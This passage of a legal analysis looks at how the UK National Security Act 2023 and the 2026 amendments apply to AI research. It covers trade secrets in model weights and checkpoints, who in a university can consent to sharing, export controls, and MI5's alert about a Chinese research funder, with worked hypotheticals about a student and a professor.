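Some developers make people apply before they can download a model. If the developer approves anyone with a university email address, the weights are "available" to experts in the ordinary sense of the word. If it approves only thirty laboratories, each of which promises not to share the weights, they probably remain secret. A defendant might argue that "generally" in section 2 applies only to the word "known", so that weights "available to" any outside expert would not be a trade secret. But almost nothing would be a trade secret on that reading, because a laboratory's own staff are experts too.

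Section 1 seldom covers published work either, because nobody restricts access to it for the country's safety, although leaked defence material can stay protected.

### What an open release leaves out

A company that releases a model's final weights usually keeps much of the work behind them secret. An unreleased checkpoint from halfway through training is still secret, but it may have little value once a better version is free. It is worth more if the company saved it with the optimizer's running averages, which let someone resume training and take it in another direction. A larger unreleased model is unaffected by the release.

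The data mixture often stays secret too. In the accompanying paper, the company might say that it trained the model on web pages, books and code but not give the proportions. Nobody can read these directly off the weights, and outsiders who test the model can only estimate them roughly. Training logs often stay secret as well. The paper normally describes the run that worked, while the logs record when earlier runs became unstable and what the engineers changed.

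Whether an unpublished result is secret depends partly on whether outsiders can reproduce it from what the company has released. Any expert can measure a released model's score on a public test in an afternoon, so that score is hard to call secret even before the paper appears. A comparison between the training method the company used and one it rejected is easier to call secret, because outsiders have only one of the two models.

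A company's practice of publishing its work can also help a defendant dispute the knowledge element of an offence. An employee whose company published the logs of its last four models might honestly and reasonably think she could share the logs of the fifth, but she would struggle to claim the same about the weights of a model that the company had announced it would keep closed.

### Is being first worth money?

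University groups often keep a result secret only so that they can publish it first. In Hall's view, published academic work is not trade secret material, but this does not exempt unpublished work. Hall also lists academics among the people most likely to be caught up in state threats, because of what they know.

The second trade-secret test requires "industrial, economic or commercial value" and does not list scientific value. Suppose a research group has a proof that explains why a popular training method works. Engineers already use the method, so the proof will not save anybody money and probably fails the test. Suppose the group also has a way to train the same models with half the memory. This technique passes because it would cut a company's spending on chips and, until it was published, give the company an advantage over rivals that didn't have it. This is true even if the professor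 only wants to publish each as a conference paper.

A prosecutor could reply that academic credit brings in money. Being first helps researchers win grants and jobs, and part of British universities' public funding depends on the quality of their research. "Economic" presumably adds something to "commercial", so it might cover this kind of gain. But to qualify, the information must lose value if experts generally come to know it, and academics earn credit by telling other experts what they have found. The group would suffer if another team put its name on the proof first, though not merely because everyone knew the proof.

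The word "potential" gives the prosecutor a better argument, since it is possible to imagine a product based on almost any AI finding. But the test would exclude almost nothing in the field if an imagined product were enough, so a prosecutor should have some evidence of potential value, such as a company's offer to license the result or a draft patent application. In Britain, publishing an invention before applying for a patent normally rules out the patent, so early disclosure can destroy commercial value that the group had not yet tried to use.

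### Who in a university can give permission

At a university, several people may have a claim to decide who can see unpublished work, whereas at a company the employer usually decides. Who has the right to decide can differ between two models on the same university server. An employer normally owns what its staff create in their jobs, but most doctoral students are not employees, and many universities let students keep rights in their own work unless a sponsor's contract provides otherwise.

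| Who agrees to the sharing | When their consent should be enough | When it probably is not |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher herself | She did the work alone, and no contract or university policy gives control to anyone else | She worked on the group's shared model, or signed her rights over |
| The principal investigator, who leads the project | The university leaves decisions about unpublished work to project leaders | The intellectual property policy reserves the decision for a central office |
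| The university | It controls the work and has made no promises to outsiders | It has promised a partner confidentiality |
| A funder | The grant terms give it control of the results | It pays for the work but has no say over who sees it |
| An industrial partner | It owns the model, or the contract lets it decide who may have it | It only has a right to use the results or to read drafts before publication |

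Section 2 requires consent from "a person who is so entitled", in the singular, so one approval is enough if a contract lets either the university or a company approve sharing. If the contract requires both to agree, neither is entitled to decide alone, and a professor with only the university's approval is acting without authority.

Publication practice makes the knowledge test harder to apply. Academics routinely send drafts, code and half-finished models to colleagues without asking a lawyer. This custom may show that project leaders have authority, or at least that a junior researcher had no reason to doubt it. It is much weaker evidence where a company has paid for the work and the researcher has signed its confidentiality terms.

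### What universities tell their researchers

In its May 2024 briefing *Advice for working with partners outside the UK*, the University of Cambridge advises researchers to check whether their work includes protected information, which it considers most likely for government data, especially on defence. It also advises them to check for export controls, confidentiality terms and limits on their freedom to publish. If a foreign government funds the project, or a partner or visitor acts for one, Cambridge says the whole team should know what the Act requires. It says the "vast majority" of outside contacts will not be relevant to the Act, but that the individual has final responsibility for each collaboration.

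This is sensible practical advice, but it is not a reliable definition of the offence. Cambridge's briefing says novel research could be a trade secret if it is subject to protective measures. Under the Act, it is enough that such measures could reasonably be expected, so a group with an unlocked server that relied on the briefing could wrongly conclude that it has no trade secrets. The briefing also describes a trade secret's value as value "to the UK", a limit that the Act does not contain, and omits retaining a trade secret from its list of prohibited acts. That omission is unfortunate because keeping files is what a departing researcher is most likely to do.

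In other places the briefing is stricter than the law. It treats export-controlled data as likely to be a trade secret, although export control lists describe what a technology can do, and a controlled design may have no commercial value. It also counts a foreign power's employees as foreign powers. Professors at state universities are civil servants in some countries, so by that definition a British academic who emailed one would be emailing a foreign power. But a prosecutor would still have to prove the link to the government.

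Other universities offer less detail on trade secrets. Imperial College London's *What is the National Security Act 2023?* is mainly about the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme. The University of Liverpool has published scenarios warning that downloading research data to an overseas university may breach export controls, and that the Act "could be relevant" if someone shares trade secrets. A researcher with an unreleased checkpoint would learn from these scenarios that she should seek advice, but not whether the checkpoint counts as a trade secret.

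She could ask her university to consult the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, which has advised on national security concerns in international projects since March 2022, according to *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). The team cannot consent on the owner's behalf, but a record that she sought and followed its advice would help show that she acted reasonably.

### A student sends a checkpoint home

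A doctoral student in Britain has a scholarship from her home government, which pays her fees and rent. Her research group is training a model that predicts how battery materials wear out. Before the group has released anything, she sends a checkpoint to her second supervisor, a professor at a state university in her home country.

She disclosed the checkpoint from Britain, so it does not matter who possesses or controls it. The checkpoint is probably a trade secret, because nobody outside the group has it, battery makers would pay for a model that saves them months of testing, and one would expect the group to guard it until publication.

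If the two universities have an agreement that lets both supervisors see all her work, she has consent and there is no offence. If the group's rules forbid anyone to send out unreleased models, she does not have consent, and she ought to know that if she has read the rules. She has a better excuse if nobody showed her the rules and her colleagues regularly send models to their own collaborators.

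The foreign power condition is the weakest part of the case against her. The scholarship is financial assistance, but the government gave it for her studies. That would change if the scholarship contract required her to send her models to a ministry, or if an official made next year's payment depend on her doing so. The professor's university is not a foreign power merely because the state owns it. Cambridge warns that some foreign universities are under their government's direct control, which is a good reason to check this one, but the prosecutor must still connect the government to this checkpoint. If she acted alone, the prosecutor must prove that she intended to benefit her government, and wanting help with her thesis is not enough. On these facts she has probably committed no offence, even if she broke the group's rules.

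Suppose that the professor asked for the checkpoint on behalf of the energy ministry, and that she knew this. The condition is then met. If she also knew she had no permission, she has probably committed the section 2 offence.

The result changes if the project is fully open and the group posts every checkpoint online as it goes. The file is then not a trade secret, and the ministry's involvement makes no difference. The result is less clear if the group plans to release only the finished model, a month later. The checkpoint is secret on the day she sends it, but the defence could argue that it has little value to lose because battery makers will soon get a better model for free.

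If the project is closed but her British supervisor agreed to the sharing, the main issue is whether he had the authority to agree. Where the university leaves such decisions to project leaders, his consent is enough, even if he knows that the ministry will receive the model. Section 2 punishes taking and sharing without permission, so an owner can give its own secrets to a foreign state without committing the offence. If he thought he was agreeing only to help with her thesis, a prosecutor could argue that he never consented to a disclosure to the ministry. If the university's policy reserved the decision for its research office, his consent was invalid, but she may have had no reason to know that. He would face more legal risk than she would, because a project leader is more likely to have read the policy.

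If a battery company owns the model, neither supervisor can give permission unless the company has delegated that power. The company's contract also helps the prosecutor, because the price paid is evidence of commercial value, the confidentiality clause shows that one would expect protective measures, and the student's signature on that clause makes it hard for her to claim ignorance. The prosecutor must then mainly prove that the ministry asked for the checkpoint and that the student knew or should have known this.

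### Where export controls go further

A researcher with everyone's consent can still break export control law. Sending listed military or dual-use technology abroad requires a government licence, and Cambridge explains that this includes know-how and research that people take overseas. The requirement applies even if the owner agrees and the recipient is a private company with no link to any state. Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt, unless there are concerns about the end use or the end user, such as a military one. The student would need to check the battery model against the list even if her supervisor, her university and the company had all approved. If the model is not on the list and nobody has concerns about its use, she can send it without a licence, even if it is a valuable secret.

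### Should the law cover more?

A professor can legally give a foreign government their research group's best unreleased model if the university approves and export controls do not apply. Some people think academic AI work needs more protection. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) summarises a study led by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The study describes British AI research as a particularly high-priority target for foreign states. It found that academics are under pressure to publish and have too little incentive to follow security guidance.

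One example from the study, reported in ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, shows a weakness in section 2. Attackers could steal tools designed to counter the misuse of AI and use them to find new ways of evading detection. Like some safety findings, such a tool may have no commercial value to lose, so section 2 might not protect it even though its theft would be dangerous. Section 1 would help only if the tool counted as protected information.

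Neil Ashdown, a security researcher, argues in RUSI's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* that more academics should adopt the habits of nuclear scientists, who generally accept that they must think about what they share and with whom. His main example is Sheffield Hallam University, where three Chinese officials threatened employees in April 2024 and demanded an end to a research project. The officials wanted to stop research rather than obtain it, so a broader secrecy offence would have done little to help. Ashdown recommends stronger leadership and a franker government strategy. The study led by the Turing Institute similarly recommends clearer guidance, more money for advice, and security training as a condition of grants.

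Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026) reports that academics criticise the tighter measures they already face. A 2023 survey cited by Times Higher Education found that security checks on research cost British universities almost £11 million a year in total. Shared equally among 150 universities, that would be about £73,000 each, which most could afford. The loss from collaborations that researchers never start because they are unsure of the law may be larger, but these are hard to count.

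Hall fears that the British powers could make people doubt whether dealing with foreign nationals is lawful. The United States concluded that its "China Initiative", a campaign against Chinese espionage, had led to perceptions of racial profiling. Students on foreign government scholarships would be among the first to attract suspicion under a broader offence, because their funding already appears to meet half of the foreign power condition.

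Australia's experience suggests that criminal law alone is unlikely to achieve much. Australia made the theft of trade secrets for foreign governments a crime in 2018, but Walker-Munro and Young, in *‘How is Research Dangerous?’*, describe prosecutions under its foreign interference laws as rare. They blame the country's slow progress on research security partly on academics' unwillingness to accept that the threat is real. The laws may still be useful outside court. By 2024 an Australian task force had carried out more than 120 operations against foreign interference, and its methods include letting suspects know that the authorities are watching.

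Extending section 2 to research that is public, or that its owner has agreed to share, would be a mistake. Parliament would need a test other than secrecy for which research to protect, and a researcher would need to know in advance whether the law covered her work. An export control list already does both, with exemptions she can check and a licence she can apply for. A narrow change has a better case if it covers safety tools and similar work whose theft would be dangerous but would not cost anyone money.

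Universities have mostly asked for help following the existing rules. The Russell Group (2024), which represents research-intensive universities, supported proportionate measures but wanted time for recent laws to become established and enough money to apply them. MPs have since argued that a better-resourced system would let universities build profitable links with China without compromising national security, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). In November 2025 a minister promised a Research Security Strategy that would set out a single government view, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025). Universities were still waiting for the strategy in late September 2026. Days later, an MI5 alert about a Chinese research funder made the issue more urgent.

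## Research funded by foreign intelligence

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, published the alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also known in English as the China Academy of General Technology, on 30 September 2026. According to MI5, the institute has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and exists mainly to fund academic research that makes the ministry better at spying. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that MI5 counted more than 100 UK-based academics who had contributed to the institute's projects. The topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding information inside messages or objects). The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

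University leaders had already heard general warnings. The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* describes a briefing at which the heads of MI5 and the NCSC told vice-chancellors from more than 70 universities how Chinese agents use LinkedIn and money to recruit staff and students. The alert went further by naming a funder, and it was the first alert MI5 had published to the public on its own.

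Press accounts of the alert differ in ways that matter legally. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) reports that the academics contributed "unknowingly". But *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a passage in which MI5 says only that some of them may not have known who was paying. A Guardian report, reposted in China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), states that the institute gave money to 100 or more academics, while MI5 refers to academics who worked on projects that the institute funded. A co-author who was paid nothing is in a much safer legal position than the professor who signed for the grant. MI5's term "UK-linked" could also include someone who lives in Shanghai but holds an honorary post in Britain.

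### What an alert can prove

In an alert, MI5 states what it believes. The passages that news outlets quoted do not identify any academic, paper or payment. MI5 may well have good evidence that it can't publish, and the Guardian reported that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence. The embassy's denial adds little, since one would expect it whether or not the allegation was true. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove the tie between the institute and the ministry with evidence that the defence could challenge, perhaps from an MI5 officer who testified partly in private.

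The alert is much better evidence of what its readers knew from October onwards. MI5 pointed academics to the offences in sections 3 and 17 of the National Security Act, which both cover what a person ought reasonably to have known given what else they knew. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) argues that it can now be said that anyone doing research with the institute's support ought to know about the ministry.

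That goes a little too far, because the test starts from facts the defendant actually knew, and a professor may never have heard of the alert. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to all vice-chancellors about it, so an email from her university forwarding his letter to staff would be better evidence against her than the document on MI5's website. Even a professor who read the alert may not know that the institute is paying for her Chinese partner's half of a project. As Wonkhe also points out, Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and it is very hard to trace where an overseas partner's money ultimately comes from.

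### Offences that need no secret

Sections 1 and 2 will not cover most of this research. A published paper is not a trade secret, because experts can read it, and sharing the work before publication is authorised if the university has agreed to it. Section 1 requires a restriction to protect the country, and nobody places one on a paper meant for a conference. If the "sensitive information" in the Guardian's report included unreleased code or a checkpoint that the university had not agreed to share, section 2 could still apply to that part.

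Section 3 creates two offences of assisting a foreign intelligence service, each with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The first covers a person who does anything with the intention of materially assisting such a service in its "UK-related activities". The second covers a person whose conduct is likely to have that effect and who knows, or ought reasonably to know, that it is. Neither offence requires that a secret be involved or that the foreign power condition be met. Prosecutors used the first offence against Howard Phillips, who offered his help to undercover British officers. The second matters more to universities, because few academics share the aims of a foreign intelligence service.

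A foreign intelligence service is "any person whose functions include carrying out intelligence activities" for a foreign power. The Act does not define intelligence activities. Hall lists the obvious ones, such as gathering and assessing information, running agents and training people in tradecraft. Paying for university research is not on that list, so it is debatable whether the institute is itself an intelligence service. Times Higher Education describes it as part of a state-owned conglomerate, but state ownership is not enough to make it an intelligence service, nor is it required, since a private contractor can qualify. A prosecutor can avoid the argument by treating the ministry as the intelligence service and the institute as paying for the research on its behalf.

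Muncaster notes that the ministry handles domestic as well as foreign intelligence, so much of its work has nothing to do with Britain. UK-related activities are those that take place in the UK, whether or not they do any harm, and those abroad that are prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests. If the ministry uses a face-recognition method only to follow people in Chengdu, a researcher in Leeds who developed it has helped the ministry a great deal but has not committed the offence. It is less clear whether the offence applies if the ministry uses the same method against Australia. Hall suggests that harm to one of Britain's close intelligence partners could damage British security directly, or indirectly through a loss of trust.

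"Materially" is also vague. Hall tentatively takes it to mean more than trivially, but worries that this would include an embassy's cook. For the likely-assistance offence, Hall expects courts may borrow from terrorism law, where judges have held that a document must be useful to a terrorist by its nature. That test covers a bomb manual but not a London street atlas. A survey of 50 published steganography methods looks more like the atlas. Working code that hides messages from the usual detection software is closer to the manual, although journalists and their sources might have honest uses for it.

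### Taking the money

The other offence that MI5 cited is section 17, *Obtaining etc material benefits from a foreign intelligence service*. It applies to anyone who obtains, accepts or keeps a material benefit from such a service and knows, or ought reasonably to know, where it came from. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or ten for only agreeing to accept a benefit. The benefit can come indirectly, for example through one or more companies. It can also go to somebody else, so a professor who accepts a grant can commit the offence even if the institute pays the money to her university.

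Hall explains that the offence appeals to prosecutors because they can rely on bank statements and on what the defendant knew about the donor. They need not show what the defendant did in return, and evidence of that may be impossible to put before a court.

The main protection is an exclusion for benefits "provided as reasonable consideration for the provision of goods or services", as long as providing them is not itself an offence. A taxi driver can therefore accept a fare from a foreign intelligence officer. For researchers, the exclusion makes this kind of funding riskier to accept the more academic freedom it allows. If the contract promises the funder a report and some code for a fair price, the payment looks like consideration for services. But money that lets a professor study whatever she likes, with nothing owed in return, looks like a gift, and the section makes no exception for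 gifts.

Prizes raise the same difficulty. The Guardian understood that some British-based academics had also received awards from the Chinese side. A £10,000 prize that nobody promised in advance is not payment for a service. A medal without money might still count as a benefit, because benefits may include anything that could lead to a financial benefit, and a medal can help someone get a better-paid job.

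Information can also be a benefit, and a private dataset that the institute supplies for training a model almost certainly is one. Hall points out that the section, read literally, also covers a member of the public who reads reports on the CIA's website. He suggests that courts may have to use the word "material" to exclude publicly available information.

### One grant and two papers

Suppose a professor at a British university is working on ways to hide short messages in AI-generated images. The institute has agreed to pay her university £120,000 for a researcher's salary and computing time, in return for a report and code that she is free to publish. That is a fair price. In May 2026 she publishes a paper with working code. By the end of September the university has spent £75,000 of the money. In November she finishes a second paper, with a method that makes the messages harder to detect,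 and sends its code to the institute two months before the journal publishes the paper.

She has almost certainly committed no offence with the first paper, even if the ministry is now using her code in London. She knew the institute's name but had no reason to connect it with spies. Her barrister could quote MI5, which accepts that many academics acted in good faith because the institute's links were obscured. The case would be different if her contact at the institute had asked whether the method would get past the filters on British government networks and told her to leave that conversation out of her report. What she knew would then have been enough to warn her, even without help from MI5.

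Leaving the paper online after the alert would be hard to describe as new conduct under section 3. The grant is a more pressing problem, because section 17 covers keeping a benefit as well as accepting one, and a person can learn the source of a benefit long after receiving it.

The £75,000 should be safe, because it was reasonable payment for work that was not an offence when she did it. The remaining £45,000 is for work she has yet to do. If that work would now break section 3, the exclusion no longer covers the £45,000.

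A person with a reasonable excuse for keeping a benefit has a defence. Hall thinks it would protect people who received gifts from foreign intelligence services before the Act came into force and have declared them to the British authorities. By the same reasoning, a university that freezes the £45,000, reports it and waits for legal advice ought to be safe for a while. It should ask before sending the money back, because section 3 lists financial benefits among the things that may assist an intelligence service. A refund of that size would hardly help the ministry to do anything in Britain, but the university would risk becoming the test case.

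The second paper puts her at much greater legal risk. Suppose she read the alert in October. She then knew that MI5 believed the institute exists to improve the ministry's espionage and that the results threaten British security, yet she gave the institute a tool for secret communication two months before anyone else had it. Her best argument is that the paper helps the people who detect hidden messages just as much. A jury might accept that about the published paper, but the argument is weaker for code that only the institute had for those two months. If she also spent an afternoon each week helping the institute's engineers run the code on their phones, she would have very little defence left, assuming prosecutors could prove the institute's tie to the ministry.

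The result could be quite different if the second paper were about training image models with less electricity, even if the alert, the funder and her knowledge of the funder were the same. Such a paper does not seem likely to materially assist spying in Britain, or spying abroad that harms Britain. If it isn't likely to, and the price is fair, her work is not an offence under section 3 and the exclusion in section 17 should apply to the payment.

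On a literal reading of the Act, a British academic can knowingly accept fair payment from an intelligence service for harmless research. The minister's letter gives a different impression. Wonkhe quotes it as asking universities to help their staff "end all arrangements" with the institute. This is sensible policy, because a professor is badly placed to judge which of her results a spy would find useful, but it does not describe what the Act forbids. MI5 was more careful and told academics who continue with such research to take their own legal advice, according to *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’: China rejects MI5 espionage alert* (Stan, 2026).

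A co-author who takes no money is mainly at risk under section 3. Suppose he works with a Chinese university and has read the alert, but the project's paperwork doesn't mention the institute. MI5 strongly advised institutions to trace the funding of any collaboration with Chinese partners. If he asks who funds the project and gets a clear written answer that turns out to be false, it is hard to argue that he ought to have known about the institute. If his partner refuses to answer and he decides not to ask again, a prosecutor could argue that he deliberately avoided finding out.

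The Act mostly does not cover academics who live and work entirely abroad, even if they have close links to Britain. Sections 3 and 17 apply to conduct wholly outside the UK by UK persons and people who work for the Crown. Section 17 also applies to anyone abroad if the benefit comes from within the UK. An honorary professor in Shanghai is probably not covered unless she is a British national.

### How much innocent research the offences cover

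Hall considers these the hardest offences in the Act to pin down, and says they create a "toxic zone" around foreign intelligence services. One of his examples is an AI researcher who posts new code on a public platform solely because he believes strongly in open collaboration. The code is likely to help a foreign service hack computers in Britain. The researcher has no funder or foreign contact, but as worded, section 3 could still apply to him if he ought to have realised who would use the code.

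This is a serious problem for AI research, where much of the useful code is public and a good deal of it would help an intelligence service, including tools that find software flaws automatically. Hall has no objection to the likely-assistance offence when someone deals directly with a foreign power and deliberately does something likely to help it with traditional spying. When the connection is as remote as this, Hall thinks the offence looks too broad, and that constructive knowledge makes it worse by bringing in naive people. Parliament did narrow the offence somewhat from the original Bill, which would have covered conduct of a kind that it was "reasonably possible" might assist a foreign intelligence service.

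Section 3 has no exclusion for reasonable payment. Hall gives the example of a shopkeeper who sells long-range binoculars to an embassy contact he ought to know is a spy, but honestly believes the man also watches birds. Hall finds it hard to see why the shopkeeper should be guilty of assisting when he could not be guilty of taking the money, and asked the government to explain. When Parliament debated the Bill, ministers answered doubts about the limits of section 3's defences by pointing to prosecutorial discretion. Hall notes that this discretion does not protect anyone from being arrested or searched.

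Copying the exclusion into section 3 would help the professor with her first paper, though she hardly needs it there. It would help her less with the second, because Hall would limit the protection to people who honestly believed that nothing sinister was going on, and she had read the alert. It would not help the researcher who posts his code for free. A better rule for him would be that publishing research to everyone is not assistance unless the author intends it to be. A few careless people would escape liability under that rule, but a foreign service can read public code however British law treats its author.

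Both offences also cover the intelligence services of friendly countries. A British academic with a grant from an American intelligence agency has to rely on a defence for conduct under an agreement or arrangement with the UK. No formalities are required, and ministers told Parliament that even an informal agreement could count. An academic who asked the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team about a Chinese funder and heard of no concerns might try to use the same defence, but advice is not obviously an arrangement, and the team may have known less than she did. The team's reply would be more useful as evidence that she had no reason to suspect anything.

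The other defences give academics little protection. A duty under Chinese law to cooperate with the ministry is not a defence, because the obligation has to be a public one under UK law. A university might try to invoke the defence for people with public functions who act for the purposes of those functions. But Hall describes it as protecting officials and others doing their public duty, which is quite different from carrying out a privately negotiated research contract.

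### If the government designated a research funder

To use section 3 or 17 against the professor, prosecutors must prove that an intelligence service was behind the institute. The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which became law on 8 July, can remove that step through a power to designate bodies, similar to the government's power to ban terrorist organisations. According to Baker McKenzie, the list of designated bodies is in a new Schedule 6A to the 2023 Act, and the power cannot be used against an individual.

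The new assistance offence is narrower than section 3 in one important respect. The government's factsheet *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) is therefore only roughly right to describe the new offences as dealing with these bodies "in the same way as foreign intelligence services". Hall, the Independent Reviewer of State Threat Legislation, pointed out the difference in his *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026), written while the Bill was before Parliament.

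| Part of the 2023 Act, as amended | What it covers | How it treats a designated body |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 1 and 2 | Protected information and trade secrets | Like a foreign power. Acting for the body, or intending to benefit it, is enough. |
| Section 17A | Supporting a designated body | As a banned organisation. Sections 3 and 17 contain no separate offence of support. |
| Section 17B | Assisting a designated body | Much like an intelligence service, but the prosecutor must show that the defendant knew or ought to have known that the conduct was prejudicial to the UK. |
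| Section 17C | Taking a material benefit from one | Like an intelligence service. The section closely follows section 17 and requires no proof of prejudice. |

The power is in force and the government has used it. On 14 July ministers laid draft regulations to designate the first three bodies, two linked to Iran and one to Russia, according to ThreatCluster's *UK Designates Foreign Bodies Under New National Security Act* (2026). The institute was not one of the three, none of which is a research body. On 17 July the government published a factsheet, *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026), that lists designated bodies. The Home Secretary has presumably not designated the institute since, because MI5's September alert does not mention the newer offences.

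If she did so now, the professor could no longer dispute the institute's ties to the ministry. Gherson's *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained* describes a designated body's connection to a foreign state as established by statute. The law firm also says that prosecutors previously had to prove a direct link to a foreign power in every case. That is wrong for the offences discussed here, because the foreign power condition can be met indirectly or by intention alone, and sections 3 and 17 do not use it.

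Designation would make it easier to prosecute someone who took an unreleased checkpoint to the institute, because the prosecutor would only have to connect them to the institute itself. The professor's legal position on her electricity-saving research would probably be the same under section 17C as under section 17, because both exclude reasonable payment for services.

Designation would also not help a co-author who cannot find out who is paying his partner in China. He would know which name to look for, but a funder that already uses two English names could easily adopt a third.
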